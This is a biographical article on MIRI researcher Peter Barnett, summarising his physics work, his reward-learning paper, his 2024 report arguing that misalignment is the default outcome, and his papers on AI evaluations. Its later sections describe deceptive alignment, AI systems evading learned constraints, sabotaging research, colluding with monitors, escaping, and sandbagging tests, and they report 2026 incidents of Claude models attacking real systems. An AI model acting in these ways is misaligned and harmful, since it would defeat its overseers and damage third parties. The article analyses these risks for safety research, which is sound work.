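# Peter Barnett: from physics to MIRI's Technical Governance Team

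## Physics, research programs and reward learning, to 2022

Peter Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works on the governance of advanced AI. He trained as a physicist in New Zealand. Between his physics research and his move to MIRI in December 2022, he went through several programs that bring newcomers into AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

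Barnett's early AI work was on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers can rarely write such a goal down in full, and a system that pursues a faulty version of it may do something useless or dangerous. MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000. This part of Barnett's career also involved MATS, a mentorship program that trains new AI safety researchers, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. At CHAI he worked on reward learning, which tries to infer from human feedback what an AI should aim for.

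### Physics at Otago

Barnett has a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago, and MIRI says he has published research in quantum optics and quantum fluids. The quantum-fluids paper is probably *Dynamics of Hot Bose-Einstein Condensates* (McDonald, Barnett and colleagues, 2019). It is about gases cold enough for many atoms to share one quantum state, but warm enough for the other atoms to keep disturbing them. The four Otago physicists derived equations for the motion of such a gas as a whole, and their solution for its center of mass closely matched simulations.

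The quantum-optics work addressed a practical obstacle to linking quantum computers. Superconducting quantum computers store information in circuits that exchange microwave photons, and thermal noise swamps those photons unless the circuits are kept within a small fraction of a degree of absolute zero. Optical photons carry far more energy, so they survive at room temperature, and they travel well through ordinary fiber. A device that converted microwave photons into optical ones without destroying their quantum information could link separate machines.

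Barnett and Longdell (2020), in *Theory of Microwave-Optical Conversion Using Rare-Earth Ion Dopants*, modeled such a device, in which a crystal containing erbium ions sits where a microwave cavity and an optical cavity overlap. A magnetic field splits each ion's lowest energy level in two. A microwave photon lifts an ion from the lower level to the upper, and a strong laser then drives it to a third, much higher level. When the ion drops back to the lowest level, it emits one optical photon whose frequency is the sum of the frequencies of the two photons it absorbed. The crystal holds about 10¹⁶ ions, whose frequencies vary slightly with their surroundings, and the model averages over this variation.

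The best efficiency measured with this setup was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 13 photons converted in every million. Barnett and Longdell predicted more than 80%. Most of the difference comes from the conditions they assumed: a temperature of 0.1 kelvin (the experiment had run at about 4), a crystal free of the isotope erbium-167, which absorbs photons without converting them, and the best value for every adjustable setting.

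Experiments have not come near the predicted 80%. King, Barnett and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Strong Coupling between a Microwave Cavity and a Spin Ensemble*, put a purified crystal in a microwave cavity and compared the results with the model. The model reproduced the main patterns in their data, but only if they assumed the ions were considerably warmer than the thermometer reading, in one case 0.67 kelvin rather than about 0.15. King, Trainor and Longdell (2024), in *Triply Resonant Microwave to Optical Conversion in Erbium-170 Doped Yttrium Orthosilicate*, added an optical cavity and reached an efficiency of 2 × 10⁻⁶. They attributed the low efficiency to ions that stayed too warm and a cavity that vibrated, and thought about 10% was plausible once both were fixed. The 80% prediction is therefore more untested than refuted. *Microwave-to-Optical Quantum Transduction of Photons for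 Quantum Interconnects* (2025), a review of the field, lists a higher efficiency of 7.6 × 10⁻³ for ytterbium, a different rare earth.

### AI Safety Camp and MATS

In 2021 Barnett joined a team at AI Safety Camp, a program in which groups of newcomers work on a research proposal. He worked online for four months with Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache and Max Clarke, and the researcher Michael Cohen mentored the team.

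They studied safe exploration. In reinforcement learning, an AI system, or agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. Trial and error is harmless in a board game, but some real-world mistakes are irreversible, so an agent can't safely learn to avoid them by making them. In 2020, Cohen and Marcus Hutter had proposed an agent that is pessimistic about unfamiliar situations and can ask for help from a mentor who acts safely. But the agent had to maintain models of its whole environment, which took too much computation in all but very simple environments.

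The team looked for a form of pessimism that needed less computation. They started from Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest estimate, or Q-value. The team's version, Distributional Q-Learning, keeps a range of possible Q-values for each action, with a probability for each value, and judges the action by a point in the lower half of that range. Suppose one action will almost certainly bring a reward of about 5, while another averages 6 but might bring anything from 0 to 12. Ordinary Q-learning would choose the second, but an agent that compares only the low ends of the ranges would choose the first and avoid the second until experience had narrowed its range.

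They tested the method in a gridworld, a small simulated board of squares, where moves and rewards were partly random. Cliffs surrounded the board, and an agent that stepped over one received zero reward from then on. The trained agent never fell, and it relied on the mentor's help less and less, then not at all. It ended up collecting more reward than the mentor.

The last result is weaker than it sounds, because the mentor chose randomly among safe actions and was easy to beat. The board was also small enough for the agent to meet every situation many times, which does not happen in real environments. Some of the team planned to move on to a continuous task, balancing a pole on a moving cart without ever dropping it, and to estimate the low-end values with a type of neural network.

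Barnett later called the camp somewhat useful as a start in AI safety, though he thought he had understood the problems poorly at the time. He considered the camp cheap and good on balance, but worried that some of its later advocacy projects could make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed.

In 2022 he took part in the first cohort of MATS, working with the alignment researcher Leo Gao. There is no record of what he produced there or why he changed fields. The short biographies that MIRI and MATS publish list his jobs without giving a motive.

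### Learning from teachers who make mistakes

At CHAI, Barnett was first author of *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), written with Rachel Freedman, Justin Svegliato and Stuart Russell. They presented the paper at a workshop on AI safety in Washington in February 2023, by which time Barnett had moved to MIRI.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does. This rule is easy to write for a game but hard to write for many other tasks. Even machine learning experts struggle to write one that makes a two-legged robot walk. Reward learning replaces the written rule with human judgments. A person, whom the literature calls a teacher, sees two samples of behavior and picks the better one. From many such choices, the system infers the reward function the person seems to have in mind. Developers train chatbots in a similar way.

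Such systems collect answers from many people but usually treat them as if they all came from one person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up without Barnett, cites three well-known language-model projects that made this assumption even though annotators and researchers disagreed in 23% to 37% of cases. Barnett and his co-authors asked what a system could gain by distinguishing between the teachers and choosing which of them to ask, whereas earlier work had concentrated on choosing the questions.

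Their model describes each item under comparison by a list of features. The reward of an item is a weighted sum of its features, so learning the reward function comes down to learning the weights. Teachers know the true rewards but sometimes pick the worse item. If the gap is the reward of item A minus the reward of item B, the probability that a teacher picks A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

β measures how reliable, or "rational," the teacher is. A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, and as β grows, the teacher gets closer to always picking the better item. The teacher makes more mistakes when the two items are close in value, as people do.

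The learner starts by assigning a probability to every possible set of weights, then updates these probabilities after each answer using Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability of the answer given those weights, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

It might seem obvious that the learner should always ask the most reliable teacher. The paper's main finding is that this is often wrong, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the learner already knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. The formula gives these rates at which a teacher picks A:

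| Teacher | If the gap is 0.5 | If the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 51% | 55% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 88% |
| β = 10 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The teacher with β = 10 picks A almost every time in both cases, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the size of the gap from the answers. If the learner initially considers the two gaps equally likely, an "A" from this teacher raises the probability of the larger one from 50% to 50.2%. An "A" from the teacher with β = 1 raises it to 59%, and a "B" lowers it to 24%. A mistake is informative because it would be much rarer if the gap were large. But a teacher who answers almost at random, as in the first row of the table, is no more useful than one who never errs.

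The advantage reverses when the learner does not yet know which item is better. If the gap is either 2 or −2, one answer from the teacher with β = 10 almost certainly identifies the better item, while an answer from the teacher with β = 1 has a 12% chance of being wrong. A sensible learner would therefore begin with reliable teachers to find out which features count for and against an item, then turn to less reliable ones to find out by how much.

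Barnett and his co-authors turned this into a rule for picking a teacher, and tried two measures of how wrong the learner's belief is. Mean squared error is the average squared distance, under that belief, between the possible weights and the true ones. Log loss falls as the belief gives more probability to the true weights. The true weights are unknown, so the learner calculates the error it expects after asking each teacher. For each teacher, it treats each possible set of weights as the true one, works out how likely each answer would be, updates its belief on that answer, and scores the result. It averages these scores according to its present belief and asks the teacher with the lowest average. Some earlier methods chose questions to rule out as much of the space of possible weights as they could. Here that goal would favor the most reliable teachers, because their answers rule out the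 most, but asking them does not always produce the most accurate belief.

The system repeatedly draws two items at random, picks a teacher by the rule, asks for a preference and updates its belief, stopping when the belief is concentrated enough. The paper includes a proof that with unlimited random questions the belief converges on the true weights, provided every teacher has a β above zero and below infinity. Each answer, on average, shifts the odds toward the true weights over any rival set, and these shifts add up without limit. A teacher with β = 0 supplies only noise, and one with infinite β never errs, so its answers show which item is better but not by how much. The proof covers any choice among teachers who meet the condition, including a random one, so any advantage of the selection rule is in how quickly the belief converges.

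The team measured that gain in a simulation about recommending restaurants. Each restaurant had three features: cleanliness and spiciness, both on a scale from 1 to 10, and whether it catered to vegans. The true weights, one per feature, lay between −10 and 10, and the learner initially treated all values in that range as equally likely. There were 21 simulated teachers, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4. In each run the learner asked 100 questions, and the team repeated the run 100 times with fresh true weights. They compared both versions of their rule with three simpler policies: always asking the teacher with the highest β, picking a teacher at random, and always asking the teacher with β = 1, the value other work often assumes. Every method used the same pairs of restaurants, so the methods differed only in their choice of teacher.

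Both versions of the rule beat all three policies, and each did best on the measure of error it was built to reduce. The most informative β also fell during a run, consistent with the reasoning about direction and size. This is good evidence that the rule works when its assumptions hold. The simulation could not test those assumptions, because the simulated teachers made mistakes in exactly the way the learner expected.

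The most important assumption is that the learner knows each teacher's β in advance. The formula contains only the product of β and the gap, so a teacher who picks A 62% of the time might have β = 1 and see a gap of 0.5, or have β = 0.25 and see a gap of 2. The learner cannot tell which from the answers alone. It can infer the size of a gap from a teacher's mistakes only if it already knows how error-prone that teacher is. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not have this information. They also note that their model keeps β fixed, though a person may be an expert on one kind of question and a poor judge of another, and that real people have systematic biases that random error does not capture.

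Another limit is that the paper represents rewards as a weighted sum of features, which is much simpler than the neural networks that real systems use. It also assumes that all the teachers have the same tastes, an awkward premise for restaurants in particular. If one diner likes spicy food and another does not, the model treats one of them as having made a mistake and uses that mistake to estimate how much the options differ in reward. The paper leaves differing tastes to later research.

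Freedman and colleagues removed some of these limits. Their system has to earn reward while it learns. At each step it either takes an action, which brings a reward it cannot see, or asks a teacher, who may charge for the answer. In their simplest illustration, one action yields apples, worth 8, and another yields bananas, worth 2. The system starts without either value, so it uses one turn to ask an expert which fruit is better and collects apples from then on. The system must decide when to ask as well as whom, and a cheap, unreliable teacher may be a better choice than an expensive expert.

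A learner in this position has to plan ahead, because getting an answer may reduce its reward now but increase it over many later steps. The rule in the earlier paper considers only the next answer. Freedman and colleagues describe it as a one-step approximation to their own method, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and answers before choosing. In a test on recommending academic papers, their method outperformed approaches that set aside a fixed period for asking questions. They also applied it to evaluating COVID-19 vaccines with costly and unreliable tests.

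They addressed the assumption about β with a procedure for estimating it from data on people's preferences. They deliberately kept the rewards simple enough for exact Bayesian updating, to separate the effect of picking teachers from the errors that large neural networks would introduce. The teachers still shared one set of values. Freedman and colleagues regard combining the views of people who want different things as an open problem in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many individuals' preferences into a single decision.

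## The argument that powerful AI will be misaligned by default

At MIRI, Barnett first worked on technical alignment. His team began with Vivek Hebbar, Barnett and Thomas Kwa, according to *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023). James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen a little later. MIRI's Nate Soares mentored the group loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Kwa found this format strange.

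Barnett's main publication from this period is *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024), a report that he persuaded Gillen to write with him. They argued that AI systems able to automate large scientific projects will probably pursue goals nobody intended, with catastrophic results, if developers build them with current methods. They thought a safe system was possible but unlikely without new methods. They wrote on their own behalf, not MIRI's. They were fairly confident in most of their individual claims, but thought the report probably contained mistakes and that a mistake could plausibly change the conclusion.

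### Why hard tasks require goals

Barnett and Gillen start their argument by defining a "powerful" AI as one that can carry out hard tasks by itself. In a task that is "hard" in their technical sense, only a tiny share of possible action sequences succeed. People can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. The work requires many different skills, including some that the AI did not acquire in training.

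Their central example is the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce the atomic bomb. They also list the Apollo program, the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The AI does not have to replace scientists altogether, but it must speed up their research dramatically. The benchmark is a 30-fold speedup, at which the AI would be doing about 97% of the work. They exclude systems that write fairly simple code, which they think can be both useful and safe.

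An AI building a fusion rocket would have to deal with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or find another supplier if the steel is poor. The design would raise problems that call for experiments, and the experiments would raise more problems. Nobody can list all these obstacles beforehand, and preparing a response to every conceivable one would take far too much computation, so the AI has to devise responses as obstacles appear. The successful responses may have nothing in common except that they lead to a working rocket, so the AI needs a way to recognize which actions lead there.

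The report's term for such an AI is "approximately consequentialist," meaning that its behavior is well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome. A purely consequentialist goal depends only on how the world ends up, whereas a constraint applies to the actions themselves. Chess has both, since the rules limit the moves and the goal is checkmate.

This claim is weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent, pursue its goal perfectly or stop at nothing. People often give up on things, but they are still goal-directed enough to have built the atomic bomb. The authors expect the system's internal workings to be messy, like those of evolved organisms, with no neat statement of the goal inside.

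Novel science also requires learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. A human supervisor could decide what an AI should learn next, but would first have to understand the problem it was working on, and research would then be little faster than it is now. The authors therefore expect the AI to direct its own learning. Partway through a long project, it will have knowledge, abilities and options that it didn't have during training.

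### What training leaves open

Behavioral training means running a model, giving feedback on its outputs and adjusting it accordingly. Barnett's earlier work on reward learning was about how a system can find out what people want. According to the 2024 report, even developers who know exactly what they want may fail to instill it, because feedback on behavior cannot distinguish between two goals that produce the same behavior.

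In one of the report's examples, people train an AI to make money legally and ethically. The AI steals from a bank account, and the training process penalizes it. It may then learn the intended goal, or it may keep the goal of making money and acquire a separate mechanism that blocks some actions resembling theft. Both versions behave identically for the rest of training. On a later, harder task, the second version might hire people or other AI systems to break the law for it, or modify itself to remove the block. The report compares the block to a person's fear of heights, which people try to overcome when it gets in their way.

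Training can also produce good behavior through a false belief. An AI that solves puzzles might stop cheating because it came to believe that cheating never works. If it later discovers that cheating does work, it has no other reason to refrain. In another example, an AI that runs a factory learns to seek influence over the employees because influence helps it run the factory, and ends up wanting influence for its own sake. An AI that understands its situation might behave well to keep its trainers from changing it, then pursue its own goal once it is confident that training has ended. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Barnett and Gillen stress that any one of these failures would be enough to misalign the AI.

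The examples show many ways training can go wrong, but not how often it does. Many goals may fit the same training record, but they are not all equally likely to result from training. If training strongly favors the intended goal, the number of alternatives matters little. The authors accept that some goals are easier to instill than others and that this depends on the training method. They do not estimate how strong the effect is, so their conclusion that training is very unlikely to produce the intended goal is a judgment.

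### Keeping control of a misaligned system

A misaligned AI might still do useful research if people could keep it under control. The report considers a hypothetical assistant that does four hours of human work almost instantly and then reports back. To work 30 times faster, a researcher with a 12-hour day needs 360 hours of output, or 90 four-hour tasks. That leaves eight minutes to read each result and set the next task. If the developers erase the assistant's memory after every task, it spends its four hours catching up. If they let it remember, it can make plans that run far beyond four hours, which a supervisor with eight minutes per task will struggle to follow.

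An AI with other goals would not care about the research itself. It could delay the project or steer it toward dead ends, which are common enough in honest research to arouse little suspicion. It could also try to escape, which the authors expect to be extremely difficult. But so is the research, and both depend on skills such as predicting a complicated system from limited evidence. A long project would also give the AI many chances to find a lapse in security.

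Developers could use other AIs to monitor a powerful AI. The authors expected this to help only modestly, because a weak monitor would not understand the work and a powerful one might collude with the AI it monitored. They conceded that control would be much easier if people could reliably read an AI's reasoning, but they did not expect that to happen without a major advance or luck.

An escaped AI would compete with people for resources and have a reason to disempower anyone able to stop it. This last step of the argument assumes that the AI has ambitious goals, since an AI with one modest goal might achieve it and stop. Barnett and Gillen answer that a trained AI's goals would have many components and that, in a system capable of ambitious projects, some of these would probably be open-ended. They asked developers to stop trying to build powerful AI through behavioral training, and Barnett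 later took up this demand as a question of government policy.

### Objections and replies

The authors also posted the report on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, as *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. A commenter named Simon objected that an AI can do science without trying to change the world. A chess program searches hard for winning moves but does nothing to stop people from switching it off, because it considers only moves on the board. An AI might likewise design a fusion rocket without aiming to get one built.

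Barnett replied that this kind of science needs measurements and experiments because existing simulations are not good enough. People will also judge an AI's research partly by how useful they expect it to be, so an AI that learns to satisfy them has to think about the world outside the laboratory. Simon granted that a system automating every part of science would be dangerous, but still saw room for an assistant that only does theory.

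Barnett conceded that his reasons applied less to mathematics. Gillen accepted that people can define a correct proof without referring to the future of the world, and said that searching for formal proofs was not the kind of task the report was about. He argued that designers have no such definition for a cancer cure and can only describe a patient who is alive and healthy.

Kwa, Barnett's former teammate, thought that dividing goals into outcomes and fixed constraints was too simple. An AI's goals may contain pointers to concepts that the AI refines over time, partly through human feedback. For instance, an AI that aims to be honest might correct its understanding of honesty as it learns. Such a goal could remain sound as the AI grew more capable, and developers might one day steer an AI toward it by adjusting the AI's internal representations of concepts.

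The authors admitted that their definitions did not handle this case properly, but replied that an AI with such a goal would still be able to overcome large classes of obstacles, which is the property that leads to danger. This answers only part of the objection, because that ability is no threat if the goal is a good one. A stronger reply in the same discussion was that developers cannot ensure they get a goal of this kind through behavioral training, and that editing internal representations will not work until people understand them much better. The disagreement is therefore still about how strongly training favors the goal that developers intend.

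Another reader found the idea of a goal with separate constraints around it speculative. The reply cited familiar human cases, such as unwanted habits and the urge to breathe in while holding one's breath. It added that the examples were meant to explain why training underdetermines goals, not to predict particular failures. A different commenter thought the conclusion required a sudden leap from near powerlessness to godlike power. The authors denied this, saying they expected weaker AIs to comply with human controls or laws at first, while gathering trust and influence until they could safely stop.

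Gillen later debated whether a highly capable AI must pursue one fixed goal in every situation or could pursue different goals in different contexts, which matters for judging present systems. His opponent thought that great ability required only the second, more flexible kind of goal pursuit. Gillen largely agreed, but he did not expect an AI to stay that flexible, because competent research involves long-term goals, which give the AI a reason to remove inconsistencies in what it pursues. He suggested that, similarly, someone who ignored money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change.

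Gillen later reviewed the report and stood by its arguments, though he thought he could now cut at least half the words and make it clearer. He still considered most research on controlling misaligned AI a waste of time. He also said the report did not seem to have spread its views much.

### The evidence from 2026

Barnett and Gillen did not think the AI systems of 2024 were dangerously capable or goal-directed. Later systems are far more capable, most visibly in mathematics. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) described hearing about a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem one week and an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow the next. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes solution in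 88 hours, equivalent to one agent running continuously for about 100 years. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, found with the company's AI, Claude.

These systems are powerful by the report's list of examples, which includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem, an achievement of a similar order to the new results. It is less clear whether they meet the report's definition. The proofs required vast searches and new ideas, but did not involve dealing with unreliable suppliers, failed experiments or patients. Claude also had help. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, relayed Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The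 systems have arguably reached the threshold in mathematics, but proofs alone do not show that they have reached it for science in general, or that they could speed up a field such as cancer research 30-fold.

After the Riemann proof, a commenter on the report called its focus on novel science a mistake, since the AIs involved had apparently behaved well and had not attempted anything like a takeover. This is a fair criticism of the report as written, because the report presents a mathematical proof as an example of work that only a dangerous kind of system could do. The AIs' apparent good behavior counts against the premise that solving very hard problems leads to dangerous goals.

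Defenders can answer that both authors had treated mathematics as a special case soon after publication. A computer can check a proof, so a misaligned AI could not pass off a false one. The report lists theorem proving among the tasks for which a misaligned AI might be trained to be useful. Defenders can add that a deceptive AI would behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding, but this defense is weaker, because observing AI systems can hardly test the argument if good behavior never counts against it.

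*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

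*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examined a separate case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often, though when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

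These incidents support the premise that training can fail to instill the constraints developers want. Like the imaginary AI that makes money, the model could recognize harm in one setting and cause it in another. The evidence for misaligned goals is much weaker, because the models were carrying out tasks their testers had set, and nothing in these findings shows them pursuing a long-term aim of their own. The incidents and proofs also don't show whether an AI's goals would change over years of self-directed learning, whether it would sabotage research that people could not check, or whether it could escape and overcome human resistance.

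There is also evidence that training is improving behavior. *Alignment will happen by default*, an optimistic essay from late 2025, reports that models exploit flaws in their training rewards less than its author had expected, and that each release seems to reduce the problem. In the Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations they believed were real.

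## Joining the Technical Governance Team and the work on AI evaluations

Barnett moved into governance while MIRI was changing its strategy, as it had done before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In late 2020 its leaders said that the research push they had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and they spent the next two years looking for better plans.

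MIRI's leaders settled on policy and public communication in 2023 because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope that governments would act. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, gave examples of the new interest. An article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and the US Senate's majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's leaders still considered policy work very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, but every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. By December 2024, MIRI described an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI systems.

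As part of the change, MIRI announced in mid-2024 that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It did so because Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that such work would produce much in the time available. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it.

The public record does not include Barnett's own reasons for switching to governance. In the misalignment report he had just written with Gillen, Barnett called on developers to stop trying to build powerful AI with current methods, so the new work was at least consistent with his views.

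### The team and Barnett's place in it

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024. She disagreed with part of the new strategy. She thought MIRI's strength in the longer run was research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. In April she and Barnett were still the team's only members, according to Stewart, and wanted to grow to five to eight people that year. They planned to study the weaknesses of AI companies' safety policies, develop alternatives, comment on draft regulations and advise policymakers. MIRI's *Peter Barnett* gives his title as "founding researcher."

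Thiergart, a computer scientist, helped develop activation steering at MATS. This is a way to change what a language model writes by altering the signals inside it as it runs. MIRI now lists her as the team's former research lead. According to her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she spent two years at MIRI, so she probably left around mid-2025. She now heads Security Level 5, which, according to MATS, develops ways for AI companies to protect their systems from attacks by powerful states.

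Aaron Scher joined in July 2024 and works mainly on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. He has a degree in psychology and had managed four research teams in another mentorship program, SPAR. David Abecassis was the lead designer of *Teamfight Tactics*, a strategy video game. He studied competition between the United States and China at MATS, with Thiergart as his mentor, and now researches strategies for dealing with the dangers of frontier AI.

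Brian Abeyta brought two decades of experience in nonproliferation, or stopping the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. According to MIRI's *Brian Abeyta*, he began at Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked on nuclear security with former Soviet countries, and was later Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council. At MIRI he works on geopolitics and AI.

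Barnett's biographies differ on his current work. MIRI's team website says he works on the uses and limits of evaluations, while MATS lists evaluations as earlier work and says he focuses on strategy and governance plans. The MATS version is probably newer, because it matches his later publications. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out a research agenda on strategy. *The Closing Window*, which Barnett wrote alone and published in June 2026, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

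He also helped set up a research fellowship, which he and three colleagues announced in December 2025 in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*. The fellowship offered 5 to 20 people eight weeks of full-time, mostly remote work at $1,200 a week. One of its main purposes was to find permanent staff. It ran in summer 2026, and MIRI has published some of the fellows' projects. One examined whether secure areas inside computer chips could let inspectors monitor AI without seeing private data. In September 2026 the team wrote in *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research* that it did not plan to run another fellowship in the near future.

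### The assumptions behind a safety test

Barnett's first major subject on the team was AI evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers use them to judge whether a system is dangerous. In 2024, evaluations were becoming central to AI safety policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each based a safety plan on them, and at a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable.

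An early form of Barnett and Thiergart's argument appears in a May 2024 letter from MIRI that lists them as contacts. The letter was addressed to Mitt Romney, one of four US senators who had proposed a framework for limiting extreme risks from AI. MIRI welcomed the proposal but wanted it to cover harm that AI systems cause on their own as well as harm from people who misuse them. Testing for autonomous harm is much harder than testing for misuse, because testers have to find out everything the system can do, not only what a person could get it to do.

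MIRI also warned that the framework's threshold, 10²⁶ operations of training computation, would go out of date. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth as many.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, November 2024) sets out what must be true for a test result to show that an AI system is safe. Testers first list the ways the system could cause harm. They cannot let it carry out a real attack, so they design substitutes, called proxy tasks, and try to get the system to do them. If it succeeds, the developer takes some precaution, such as not releasing it; otherwise, the developer treats it as safe to release.

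That last step depends on several assumptions. The list of threats has to be complete, including any that the AI might notice but people might not. Each proxy task also has to test an ability the system would need to cause the harm. Suppose testers worried about attacks on a power company check whether a model can find software flaws. A model that fails might still be able to trick an employee into revealing a password. Finally, testers have to elicit the system's full abilities. A poorly worded request or a missing tool can make a capable system look harmless.

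Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because testers would only have to match the ingenuity of human attackers. They saw no current way to justify them for a system acting on its own. Such a system might find methods that no person had considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

Developers also want to know whether their next model will be dangerous, because some systems may be unsafe even to create. Thieves could steal one, or it could break out of the computers that contain it. Developers therefore look for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the dangerous abilities require the precursors, and if the precursors appear early enough for the developer to stop. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden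 back door, but Barnett and Thiergart knew of no general method for predicting the order in which abilities appear or the gap between them. If a single improvement in training produced both the precursor and the dangerous ability, the developer would get no warning.

Forecasters also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data, better algorithms and more computation. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might be feasible if the law required developers to report honestly. Turning that information into accurate forecasts is harder. Forecasters usually earn trust through a record of successful predictions, and there may be too few generations of models to build that record before the models become dangerous.

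They proposed that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, except where publication would be dangerous, and to defend them before outside experts. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed too great a danger, or if the developer could not justify the assumptions. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions held "with very high probability."

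The second condition is much stricter than a disclosure rule. Barnett and Thiergart had argued that nobody could adequately justify several of these assumptions for autonomous systems. A regulator who agreed and applied the rule strictly would have had to stop high-risk development at once, whatever the tests found. They didn't specify which systems count as high-risk or what probability is high enough, and how much the rule would restrict in practice depends on both.

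### What tests can and cannot establish

The following month, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined what a test result proves in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A success sets a lower bound on a system's ability, since a model that breaks into a test computer can do at least that much. A model that fails might still succeed with better tools, further training or a different prompt, so a failure does not set an upper bound.

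Their best example comes from cybersecurity. CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. In Project Naptime, researchers at Google then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools around a model that help it carry out a task. With this scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

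Suppose the model's developer had promised to stop if it could exploit half of these flaws. The model scored 5% on the original test, so it would have passed, and the developer would have released a model that could exploit all of them. The threat was on the list and the task measured it directly, but the assumption about elicitation was false. The original test would have caught the model only if the limit had been 5% or lower, and the developer could not have known this beforehand.

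The example shows how badly a test can underestimate a model, but a better test exposed the mistake. Testers might therefore get close enough to a model's real limits by working harder. Barnett and Thiergart thought this was possible in principle for misuse, because testers need to find only what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or if someone steals them. Testers may also be far less capable than a hostile state's specialists. Barnett and Thiergart thought that the tests of the time did not meet the conditions needed to find everything attackers could do with a model.

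They considered the limits fundamental for autonomous systems, as long as people have to judge those systems by their behavior. A misaligned system might use abilities that testers never found, or recognize a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Some researchers have proposed training a model on the tested task to force it to show its ability. This may work for known kinds of software flaws, but people can't supply training examples of an attack that nobody has thought of.

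Testers can also look for bad intentions directly by setting up a "honeypot," an apparent chance for the system to do harm without anyone noticing. If it takes the chance, they have evidence of bad intentions. If it doesn't, it may be trustworthy or it may have spotted the trap. Barnett and Gillen had made a similar point about training, that good behavior is compatible with many different goals. Testing a system before release can prevent misuse by the public, but a powerful misaligned system might escape human control before then, during training or while the company is using it internally.

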